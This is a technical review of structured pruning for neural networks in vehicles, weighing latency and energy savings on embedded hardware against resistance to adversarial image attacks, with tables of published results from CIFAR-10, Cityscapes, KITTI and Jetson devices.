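# Structured pruning under robustness constraints for vehicle neural networks

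## Pruning, adversarial attacks and the limits of a vehicle's computer

Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or layers from a neural network, leaving a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. Engineers prune networks to make them run faster and use less energy on modest computers, such as the one in a car, which is less powerful than the machines that trained the network. A driving network must also withstand attackers, who may change what its camera records, slightly or in one spot, to cause errors. The networks that best resist such changes tend to be large. The goal of structured pruning under robustness constraints is to fit a network within the limits of the vehicle's computer without making it easier to fool.

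In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) built a car in the CARLA driving simulator that has to recognise traffic lights through a single front camera. One network receives the camera picture and the car's speed and outputs the steering, throttle and brake commands. It processes the picture with a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network of 34 layers. Traffic lights cover few pixels, so it is hard to save computing time without missing them. When Weng and Yun scaled the picture down to three quarters of its size to reduce computation, the car ran more red lights, though it kept to its lane about as well as before. Pruning reduces computation by removing parts of the network rather than shrinking the picture.

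### Filters, channels and masks

A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. For the camera picture, the channels are red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the stack. At every position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the sums form one output channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore passes 64 channels to the next layer.

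He and Xiao (2023), in *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the weights of layer *l* as an array of size N<sub>l+1</sub> × N<sub>l</sub> × K × K. The layer has N<sub>l+1</sub> filters, each with one K × K square of weights, called a kernel, for each of the N<sub>l</sub> input channels. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters and 3 × 3 kernels has 36,864 weights. Removing 16 filters removes a quarter of these weights. The layer then produces 16 fewer channels, so every filter in the next layer can drop its 16 kernels for those channels, which shrinks that layer by a quarter too.

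A mask records such decisions as zeros and ones, where zero means "remove" and one means "keep". In unstructured pruning, every weight has its own entry. The zeros are scattered through the array, whose dimensions stay the same, so an ordinary processor still multiplies by them. He and Xiao note that this kind of pruning often compresses a network a great deal but needs special hardware or software to make it run faster. In structured pruning, one entry governs a whole filter, so an engineer can delete the filters marked zero and store a smaller, dense layer that runs faster with standard libraries.

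Choosing the mask is an optimisation problem. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of methods that prune with attacks in mind, state it as

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's *p* parameters (single weights or whole filters, depending on what the method removes), and θ ⊙ m multiplies each parameter by its entry in the mask. ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, which may be at most *k*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the masked network is on training picture x<sub>i</sub> with correct label y<sub>i</sub>. Sparsity is the share of parameters the engineer wants to remove, so at 90% sparsity, *k* is a tenth of *p*. The formula limits how many parameters remain but does not account for running time, energy use or adversarial attacks.

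Nobody solves the problem exactly, because there are almost 490 trillion ways to keep 48 of 64 filters in a single layer. Most methods therefore give each filter an importance score, an estimate of how much the loss would rise without it, and remove the filters with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which assumes that small weights contribute little. He and Xiao report that this assumption does not always hold, and some methods instead remove filters that nearly duplicate others in the same layer. After pruning, the network is fine-tuned, or trained further, to recover lost accuracy. Other methods choose the mask before training or adjust it during training.

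### What an attacker may do

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified picture *x* as another valid picture *z* that lies within a distance ε of *x*, called the perturbation budget, and that the network classifies wrongly. In the most common version, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. A person would still recognise a red light after a change this small. A sticker on a traffic sign needs a different limit, because it may completely change a small number of pixels.

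Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it can only be interpreted if the attack and its budget are known. It also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must either query the network or prepare the attack on a substitute.

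The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

At each step, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attack moves the value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget *S* around the original picture. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, then attacked it in several ways with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

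| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one full-size step | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD prepared on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD prepared on a copy trained only on clean pictures | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. A pruning paper that reported only the last attack could claim almost perfect resistance.

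PGD also has weaknesses, which Croce and Hein attribute to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. If a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack stops making progress, even though a small change to the input may be enough to cause an error. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a positive constant does not change its decisions, but it can make the attack work again.

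To remedy this, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and one of these maximizes a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, is also white-box, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that may query the network up to 5,000 times per run. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They also compared single attacks on 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step PGD with the usual loss and 48.53% under their adaptive version with the new loss. This gap of about six points is larger than the reported differences between many pruning methods, so a comparison under fixed-step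 PGD alone is weak evidence of which method is more robust.

AutoAttack is still used to measure robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) relies on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack and, by the paper's count, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. Some papers run a reduced version of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests only a quarter of the images, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

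### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the standard defence. It replaces the ordinary training problem with one in two layers:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner part of the formula represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ<sub>i</sub> within the budget that maximizes the loss on picture *i* while the weights stay fixed. The outer part represents the defender, who looks for weights that keep this worst loss small. In practice, the computer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures and then updates the weights on the altered pictures. If the worst loss were small for every training picture, no attack within the budget could succeed on those pictures. However, PGD only approximates the maximum, so the actual guarantee is weaker, and it doesn't cover attacks outside the budget.

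Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch, so training requires several times as much computation. This extra computation happens before the car is built, and adversarial training does not change how long a network of a given size takes to recognize a traffic light.

Robustness tends to require a larger network, which is a problem for a vehicle's computer. In the same 2017 experiments, the smallest networks learned to read handwritten digits from clean pictures, but under adversarial training against PGD they ended up giving the same answer for every picture. Mądry and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier only has to separate points, whereas a robust one has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around those points, which takes a more complicated boundary. Wider networks did better. Nine years later, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a WideResNet-94-16,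 a very large network for a car, as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. But the same list has a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 in ninth place and a WideResNet-70-16 in forty-third. Training therefore seems to matter a good deal as well as size, which leaves some hope that a large robust network contains a small robust one.

### Why the car sets fixed limits

Unlike a data centre, a car cannot add machines when it runs short of computing power, and it has to respond in time. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets the limit at 100 milliseconds from sensor to decision, because the fastest human reactions take 100 to 150. It argues for judging a system by its slowest responses (the 99th or even the 99.99th percentile) rather than its average, since one late response can cause an accident. More recently, *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework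 for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) tests similar deadlines, of 80 to 100 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, and treats predictable latency within the limit as more important than lower latency.

The physical reason is simple. Weng and Yun write the stopping distance of a car at speed *v*, with greatest braking *a* and latency *L*, as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL$$

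At 50 km/h, and with braking of 7 m/s², the first term is about 14 metres. Each 100 milliseconds of latency adds another 1.4 metres, which the car covers before it begins to react to the red light. In their simulator, the car completed at least 91.65% of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. At 200 milliseconds it completed at most 8.35% and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each setting was tested in only 12 runs, and in the slow settings the network also issued commands less often, so delay alone may not explain the whole drop. Still, a drop this sharp means that the benefit of pruning depends on the network's starting latency. Cutting latency from 150 milliseconds to 100 could decide whether the car is usable, while cutting it from 60 to 40 may do little for the driving, though it frees time for the other programs that share the deadline.

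A vehicle's computer has to run many programs. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, detecting objects, tracking them and locating the car each took more than 100 milliseconds on a 16-core server, and neural networks accounted for 99.4% of the detector's running time. Graphics processors cut the slowest response times by a factor of 169 but used a lot of power, and every 100 watts of computing required another 77 watts of air conditioning. Lin and colleagues estimated that a computer with three graphics processors at full load would reduce an electric car's range by 6% on its own, and by 11.5% including cooling and storage.

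Hardware has improved since 2018. NVIDIA (2025) rates its DRIVE AGX Thor development kit, a current computer for automated vehicles, at 350 watts. NVIDIA's product page, *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, lists up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 64 gigabytes of memory for Thor, compared with 254 trillion and 32 gigabytes for its predecessor, Orin. Memory bandwidth rose far less, from 200 to 273 gigabytes per second, so a network limited by how fast it can fetch weights will not run four times as fast.

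Pruning is still useful as chips get faster because the networks are growing too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys systems that go from sensors to a driving plan in one trained model. It describes designs that add language models and learned simulations of the road, and notes that benchmark papers often underreport latency, memory and power use.

### Four claims

The case for slimming a driving network without weakening it rests on four claims.

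1. Removing filters or channels saves energy and time on the device itself, and not merely on paper.
2. A pruned network can keep the resistance to attack that the full network had, or most of it.
3. One procedure can meet a latency limit and a robustness requirement together.
4. The results hold for driving tasks, and for the attacks that a car may actually face.

Separate evidence of speed and of resistance to attack does not show that one network has both, because the evidence may come from different networks. Piras and colleagues catalogue 26 methods of robust pruning, which use attacked pictures to train the network or to choose what to remove. According to their table, half of these methods can remove only single weights. Such a method may preserve resistance well but leave the traffic-light network as slow as it was. Industry has also tended to treat speed and resistance separately.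 *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose contributors include engineers from BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch, covers attacks and compression in different chapters, as separate tools for safety-critical networks.

The claim about driving extrapolates furthest from the usual evidence. A CIFAR-10 test measures only whether the network correctly classifies single small pictures. A car's camera captures the same traffic light in many frames, perhaps through rain or glare, and the network passes each reading to the software that plans and steers. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that these later stages can amplify an error in perception, and that tests on still pictures rarely capture the result. A single misread frame may also do no harm if the network reads the next one correctly in time.

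## What removing channels saves in operations, time and energy

The number of operations that pruning removes can be calculated without running the network. How much time and energy this saves depends on the processor and the compiler, so it has to be measured on the device.

### What an ordinary processor can skip

Engineers prune neural networks in pieces of five sizes, from a single weight to a whole layer. Smaller pieces give them more choice in what to remove, so the network usually loses less accuracy at the same sparsity, but removing them brings little benefit on an ordinary processor.

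| Pruned unit | What is left of the layer | What it takes to run faster |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Same dimensions, with zeros scattered through them | Hardware or software that skips single zeros |
| Pattern | Same dimensions, with a few weights in a set arrangement in every kernel | Software that groups kernels by pattern |
| Kernel | Same channels, with some links between input and output channels missing | Software that skips the missing kernels |
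| Channel or filter | A smaller, dense layer | Standard libraries |
| Layer | Nothing | Standard libraries |

Scattered zeros waste multiplications. Balasubramaniam, Sunny and Pasricha (2023) point out in *R-TOSS*, a study of object detectors for vehicles, that these zeros also give parallel threads unequal amounts of work, so some threads wait for others. The zeros also make memory access irregular, which reduces the benefit of the processor's cache.

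Pattern pruning is a compromise in which every kernel has one of a few known arrangements, so a compiler can prepare efficient code for each. In *Achieving Real-Time Object Detection on Mobile Devices with Neural Pruning Search* (2021), Zhao, Niu and colleagues used a program to search for the best kind and amount of pruning for each layer, taking the compiler's optimisations into account. The resulting detector, based on YOLOv4, ran in 55 milliseconds on an ordinary phone. That speed comes from the pruning and the compiler together, so a carmaker whose chip has a different compiler cannot count on it.

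Unlike channel pruning, removing a whole layer saves the fixed time a processor spends starting that layer. Removal is easiest where a shortcut carries the layer's input past it, because the signal still reaches later layers.

### Scoring the channels

Scoring filters by weight magnitude needs no data at all. He and Xiao write the score as the norm of filter *i*:

$$\|F_i\|_p = \Big(\sum_{w \in F_i} |w|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

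With *p* = 1, the score is the sum of absolute values, and with *p* = 2, large weights count for more. The score has a weakness in modern networks because a batch-normalisation layer usually follows the convolution and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by ten would therefore raise its score tenfold but leave the network's output practically unchanged.

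Many methods therefore take the score from the batch-normalisation layer. After standardising a channel to ẑ, the layer outputs γẑ + β, where the network learns the scale γ and the shift β in training. If γ is near zero, the channel's output hardly varies from image to image. Network Slimming, an influential method of this kind, adds a penalty on the size of every γ to the training loss, which pushes many of them towards zero. It then removes the channels with the smallest values. However, a channel with γ near zero may still pass on the constant β, which later layers may have come to rely on.

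Other methods estimate the change in loss directly. Changing the weights by Δw changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g^{\top}\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H\, \Delta w$$

where *g* is the gradient and *H* the matrix of second derivatives. Removing a weight *w* means changing it by −*w*, so the first term becomes −*gw*. One common score squares this product for every weight in the filter and adds up the squares. The gradients come from the same computation that trains the network, which makes the score cheap. The second term holds more information, but *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so a layer with 73,728 weights would need more than five billion entries, and methods that use *H* have to approximate it. Robust pruning can use the same scores with the loss on attacked pictures in place of the ordinary loss.

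These basic scores all rank a filter by how much removing it would harm the network. They ignore the operations, time and energy that removing it would save.

### Parameters, operations and memory traffic

Take a layer with 64 input channels, 128 filters and 3 × 3 kernels, whose output channels are grids of 56 × 56 numbers. Every weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate operation at each position, so a single picture requires

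$$3 \times 3 \times 64 \times 128 \times 56 \times 56 \approx 231 \text{ million operations.}$$

Halving both channel counts leaves 32 input channels and 64 filters. The layer then needs about 58 million operations, a quarter of the original number, because the number of operations is proportional to the product of the input and output channel counts.

The same 73,728 weights on a 28 × 28 grid would need only 58 million operations. Grids shrink as the signal moves through a network, so a parameter near the input tends to be used in far more operations than one near the output. Pruning can therefore remove most of a network's parameters without removing most of its operations.

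Latency also depends on memory. If the processor reads every input and weight once and writes every output once, the original layer moves about 676,000 numbers and the halved one about 319,000. Operations therefore fall to 25% of the original, but memory traffic falls only to 47%. The smaller layer does roughly half as many operations for each number it moves, so it is more likely to keep the processor waiting for data. Removing channels also does not reduce the time needed to start each layer. A chip draws some power even while it waits, so waiting adds to the energy used.

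### Channels that a residual connection ties together

The ResNet-34 in Weng and Yun's simulated car, like most image networks since 2015, contains residual connections. Each one adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, channel by channel, so the input and output must have the same channels in the same order.

Suppose each side has four channels, and pruning by score removes channel 3 from the input and channels 1 and 4 from the output. No channel is removed from both sides, so the sum still has four channels, and the next layer can't drop any input channels even though three of the original eight are gone.

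Engineers can leave layers with tied channels unpruned, which limits the savings, or give the tied channels one shared score and remove them together. Several methods find these groups automatically, and removing whole groups lets the network keep using ordinary addition. *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tessier, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) instead lets every layer keep its best-scoring channels and changes the addition.

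Their program first finds everything pruning has disconnected. It copies the network, replaces each weight with its mask entry, removes biases and activation functions, and feeds in an image of all ones. All numbers in this copy are zero or positive, so signals cannot cancel out. A weight with a zero gradient therefore has no path from input to output, and the program deletes it from the real network. The program then replaces each addition with an operator that holds two lists of indices, one for each input, which match every channel of the sum to a channel of that input or to none.

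The operator can make a network slower when only a small share of its channels is removed. Before adding, it copies each reduced stack of channels into a temporary stack of the full size, using a command named ScatterND that TensorRT, NVIDIA's optimising software, supports poorly. Tessier and colleagues pruned 10% of the filters of HRNet-48, a large network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. This removed 6.26% of its parameters, but latency rose from 318.7 milliseconds to 369.8. Without the reshaping steps, the pruned network would have taken 314.3 milliseconds, slightly less than the original.

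### The Stellantis energy measurements

The same team, from the carmaker Stellantis and the engineering school IMT Atlantique, pruned HRNet-48 much further and measured how much energy it used in *Energy Consumption Analysis of pruned Semantic Segmentation Networks on an Embedded GPU* (Tessier, Gripon and colleagues, 2022). They trained the network on Cityscapes, a collection of high-resolution street photographs with labels for 19 classes. The unpruned network reached 77% mean intersection over union, a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

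They ranked filters by batch-normalisation scale across the whole network, so some layers lost more filters than others. They compared two ways of training the network for pruning. Slimming penalises all the scales and prunes in three steps, with 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning after each. SWD starts with a negligible penalty on the filters to be removed and raises it throughout training until their weights are close to zero.

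To measure energy, the team ran the network on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, in its 30-watt mode. After 100 warm-up runs, the network processed 1,000 inputs while a system tool, tegrastats, recorded the power draw every second. The team then added up the power over the whole run to get the energy in joules. This method is sound for large inputs, where a run lasts about four minutes and yields about 240 readings. Results for the smallest inputs are coarser because a run takes less than half a minute. The total also includes the computer's idle power.

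Pruning reduced energy use once enough filters were removed. But HRNet-32 and HRNet-18, which are unpruned, narrower versions of the same design, used less energy than an HRNet-48 pruned to the same number of operations. The latencies for 512 × 1024 pixel inputs show the size of the difference. The table gives parameters and operations as shares of the full HRNet-48.

| Network | Parameters kept | Operations kept | Latency | Without reshaping | Convolutions only |
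|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet-48 pruned with SWD | 40.0% | 48.2% | 245.2 ms | 196.0 ms | 188.0 ms |
| HRNet-48 pruned with Slimming | 30.0% | 48.8% | 248.1 ms | 199.8 ms | 191.9 ms |
| HRNet-32, unpruned | 44.9% | 48.4% | 158.3 ms | 158.3 ms | 147.7 ms |

In the companion paper, the full HRNet-48 took 318.7 milliseconds on the same computer with the same input size. Removing about 52% of its operations with SWD therefore saved 23% of the time, while switching to HRNet-32 saved 50%.

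The SWD network was 86.9 milliseconds slower than HRNet-32, and the reshaping steps account for 49.2 of them. The other 37.7 milliseconds include slower convolutions, which took 27% longer in the pruned network despite an almost equal operation count. Tessier and colleagues suspect that TensorRT used slower routines because the unusual reshaping steps prevented it from optimising the layers around them. Irregular channel counts may also have contributed, because graphics processors handle numbers in fixed-size blocks and a half-filled block takes as long as a full one. The experiment does not separate these causes. A better reshaping operator would close more than half of the gap and perhaps all of it.

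Slimming kept a quarter fewer parameters than SWD but left slightly more operations and slightly higher latency. Both methods tended to keep the parameters that cause many operations. Tessier and colleagues think an accidental bias in the score is the more likely explanation. They rejected the idea that these parameters matter more, because SWD kept fewer operations than Slimming and was also more accurate at the same parameter count.

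They also found that pruning HRNet-18 gave better accuracy for a given amount of energy than pruning HRNet-48, and they advise starting from a network close to the desired size. This advice is harder to apply to a network that must resist attacks, because wider networks tend to be more robust, and starting from a narrow one gives up that advantage.

### Pattern pruning on object detectors

R-TOSS prunes detectors, the networks that draw a box around each car or pedestrian. It removes weights in patterns rather than removing whole channels. Each pattern keeps two or three of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 kernel and sets the rest to zero. Balasubramaniam and colleagues discarded patterns whose remaining weights are not adjacent and cut the total to 21. For each kernel, R-TOSS picks the pattern that preserves the most weight magnitude, and layers with linked channels share their patterns.

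Detectors also contain many 1 × 1 kernels, which cannot have a pattern because they hold only one weight each. They make up 68% of the kernels in YOLOv5, one of the two detectors in the study. R-TOSS groups nine of them into a temporary 3 × 3 kernel, prunes it like any other, and returns the weights to their original positions.

The tests used KITTI, a standard set of traffic scenes. The results below are for the small version of YOLOv5 on a desktop graphics card. Accuracy is measured as mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds objects and draws their boxes in the right place.

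| Weights kept per kernel | Sparsity | Accuracy | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 72.6 | 11.09 ms | 0.97 J |
| 4 | 55% | 70.5 | 10.98 ms | 0.91 J |
| 3 | 66% | 78.6 | 6.90 ms | 0.48 J |
| 2 | 77% | 76.4 | 6.50 ms | 0.45 J |

On a Jetson TX2, an older embedded computer, the two-weight version ran 2.15 times as fast as the unpruned detector and used 57% less energy. These savings are larger than those Stellantis found, but the evidence is weaker. Going from four weights to three cut latency by 37%, but going from three to two cut it by only 6%, though sparsity rose by about 11 percentage points each time. Balasubramaniam and colleagues credit the higher sparsity, which cannot explain such uneven gains. They don't describe how they measured energy or which software skipped the zeros. For RetinaNet, the second detector, the two-weight version's energy saving is 56% in the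 abstract but 70% in the body of the paper.

The unpruned YOLOv5 took 742 milliseconds on the TX2. A 2.15-fold speedup would reduce that to about 345 milliseconds, still more than three times the 100-millisecond limit that Lin and colleagues set for the whole path from sensor to decision. Balasubramaniam (2025), in *Optimizing Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, has since combined pattern pruning with quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, for 3D detectors.

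### Measurements on newer computers

The most careful recent test on the Jetson AGX Orin, the Xavier's successor, shows that pruning can bring little benefit. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one network finds speed-limit signs and a second, tiny one reads the number. They pruned the sign finder, a YOLOv5n, from 1.77 million parameters to 0.70 million in six steps, using a score based on the estimated change in loss. They kept every channel count a multiple of 8.

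They then discarded the pruned weights, deleted the same channels from the original trained network and retrained the smaller network with the full network as its teacher. Averaged over five training runs, it matched the full network's mean average precision of 70.7 on validation images. The same small network trained from random weights scored half a point lower. With that version, the complete system recognised 1.4 percentage points fewer signs on a camera that had supplied no training images. Because both small networks had the same shape, the inherited weights accounted for the difference.

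Pruning halved the convolution operations. Park and colleagues timed both networks on the Orin's graphics processor (GPU) and on its deep-learning accelerator (DLA), a separate circuit that runs only neural networks.

| Processor and number format | Latency, full | Latency, pruned | Energy above idle, full | Energy above idle, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, 16-bit | 3.01 ms | 2.79 ms | 15.5 mJ | 13.1 mJ |
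| GPU, 8-bit | 2.65 ms | 2.67 ms | 13.2 mJ | 12.1 mJ |
| DLA, 8-bit | 2.17 ms | 2.06 ms | 8.9 mJ | 8.3 mJ |

Removing half the operations cut latency by at most 7% and energy above idle by at most 15%. Moving the unpruned network from the GPU in 16-bit numbers to the DLA in 8-bit numbers cut latency by 28% and energy above idle by 43%. A network this small probably leaves much of the GPU unused, so that starting layers and moving data take most of the time. Park and colleagues also timed the complete system, which takes 9.73 milliseconds per frame, largely because ordinary program code resizes the picture and decodes the boxes. Pruning saves about 0.1 milliseconds of that on the DLA.

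*A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) also reports that structured pruning speeds networks up less on the AGX Orin than on weaker devices, even with channel counts in multiples of 32. It attributes this to GPU software being built for dense operations, which is unconvincing because removing channels leaves dense layers. It seems more likely that the AGX Orin's powerful GPU was never fully used, even before pruning.

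A network that uses the Orin's full capacity gains much more. *SPAR* (2026) prunes π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Removing 90% of the channels inside its processing blocks cut latency from 295 milliseconds to 171, and pruning the connections between blocks as well brought it to 149. Memory use fell from 7.1 gibibytes to 2.6. Light pruning again achieved little, since removing 10% of the inner channels cut latency by only 4%. The tests used robot tasks rather than driving, but driving systems with language models are similar to π0.5.

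Pruning a language model can change how much it writes as well as how fast it runs, a complication that a traffic-light classifier does not have. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) prunes two language models that run one after the other on a small robotic vehicle with an AGX Orin. The first makes a driving decision and passes it as text to the second, which helps to control the vehicle. Removing 45% of the first model raised its speed from 45 to 58 words or word fragments per second. But removing 20% of the second model and leaving the first intact doubled the second model's latency, from about 4.1 seconds to 8.2. The fastest setting pruned only the first model, by 20%, and cut total latency by 19.5% with a 0.8% loss in task performance.

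In these tests, neither sparsity nor the operation count predicts latency well enough to plan a car's computing. Some pruning methods therefore use a table of latencies measured on the target device.

### How much of the car's energy is at stake

A computer that draws power *P* in a car travelling at speed *v* uses *P*/*v* of energy per kilometre, so it takes a larger share of the car's energy in slow traffic. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (Peltonen, 2026) estimates that 1,000 watts of computing add about 5% to the consumption of an electric car that needs 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres. This estimate is consistent with a speed of about 100 km/h. At 40 km/h the same computer would add 13 to 17%, if the car's other consumption stayed the same.

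Mohan, Sripad and colleagues (2019), in *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification*, offer a better basis because they calculated the energy use of an automated Tesla Model 3 second by second over standard speed profiles. Raising the computer's power draw from 150 to 500 watts increased consumption from 244 to 259 watt-hours per mile in mixed driving, and from 195 to 214 in the city. Since energy use in the model rises in proportion to the computer's power draw, the computer's share of the total is about 3% in mixed driving and 4% in the city at 150 watts, and about 8% and 13% at 500 watts. NVIDIA's Thor kit, rated at 350 watts, would fall between the two.

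Estimates of how much power automated cars draw differ widely. Peltonen cites unofficial figures of 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's driver assistance and 800 to 1,000 watts for robotaxi functions. Sertac Karaman of MIT told InsideEVs that one kilowatt per car is a reasonable goal for the next three to five years. *Debunking the Myth of High Consumption* argues that research based on test vehicles overstates the needs of commercial ones. The trade magazine Motor Transport reports a study in which prototype robotaxis used only about 57% of their power for propulsion. The remaining 43% covers sensors, fleet management and even the storage of video outside the car, as well as the onboard computer.

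Pruning can reduce only part of the computer's share. Suppose the computer uses 8% of the car's energy, neural networks account for all of it, and pruning halves their consumption. The car would save 4%, but real savings must be smaller because other programs also use power and an idle chip still draws some. Pruning Park and colleagues' sign finder saves only 2.4 millijoules per frame on the GPU, or 0.07 watts at 30 frames per second. Pruning also doesn't reduce the power that sensors use. Peltonen tested an Orin with a lidar and three cameras in a laboratory. While the computer recorded sensor data without running a neural network, the whole system drew 108 watts, of which the computer used only 35.

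## What ordinary pruning does to adversarial resistance

Ordinary pruning removes parts of a network and fine-tunes the rest without regard to adversarial attacks. Whether this makes the network easier to fool depends on how resistant it was before pruning.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned two versions of a WideResNet-28-4 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. One version was trained only on clean pictures, while the other was also trained on pictures altered by PGD. They removed the filters with the smallest average weights from both versions.

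| Training | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 0% | 95.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean pictures only | 60% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Clean and attacked pictures | 0% | 87.3% | 47.1% |
| Clean and attacked pictures | 50% | 87.3% | 47.8% |

The normally trained network had almost no resistance for pruning to remove. If a paper reports that pruning made such a network several points more robust, it must have used a weaker attack or a smaller budget, and a competent attacker could probably still fool the pruned network on nearly every picture. The adversarially trained network classified almost half of the attacked pictures correctly, so a change of a few points in that accuracy is a real gain or loss.

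### Conflicting results for normally trained networks

Wang and colleagues concluded that pruning makes networks more vulnerable. Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing 75% of its parameters by pruning whole filters lowered clean accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step, accuracy was 70.3% before pruning and 52.8% after, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1. PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0.3% or less.

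Also in 2018, Guo, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They removed the smallest third of the remaining weights, retrained the network, and repeated this up to 16 times. They measured accuracy under FGSM and a randomised version of it. They also ran DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that causes an error, and recorded the size of that change. For digits and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell sharply.

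Guo and colleagues also tested two extremely sparse digit networks from earlier work. One, at 98% sparsity, classified 38.2% of pictures correctly under FGSM, compared with 26.6% for its dense original, but DeepFool could fool it with a 20% smaller change. So pruning made this network look stronger under one attack and weaker under the other. The other network, at 99% sparsity, did worse on both measures.

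A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that it did not explain why workshop papers from that year had found the opposite. The results may differ partly because the teams pruned by different amounts. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that resistance can drop before clean accuracy does. A network chosen by clean accuracy alone may therefore have already lost some resistance. Wang and colleagues also pruned in one step, which gave the network less chance to adapt.

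*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021), a much larger study, supports this explanation. It combined nine pruning methods with four networks and three attacks, each at four strengths. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, then pruned by removing the smallest individual weights across the whole network.

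| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Up to 120 pixels changed | Carlini-Wagner, budget 20 | PGD, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 33.9% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 37.2% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| 94% | 86.0% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 15.8% |

Clean accuracy was highest at 87.5% sparsity, but accuracy under PGD attack had already fallen by nine points at that level. Measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

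The gains at 50% sparsity are weaker evidence. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images, so a gain of three points is about eight images, although they averaged five training runs. Their largest PGD budget was also only 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255. Even this budget cut the unpruned network's accuracy by more than half, so its accuracy would probably have been very low at the usual budget.

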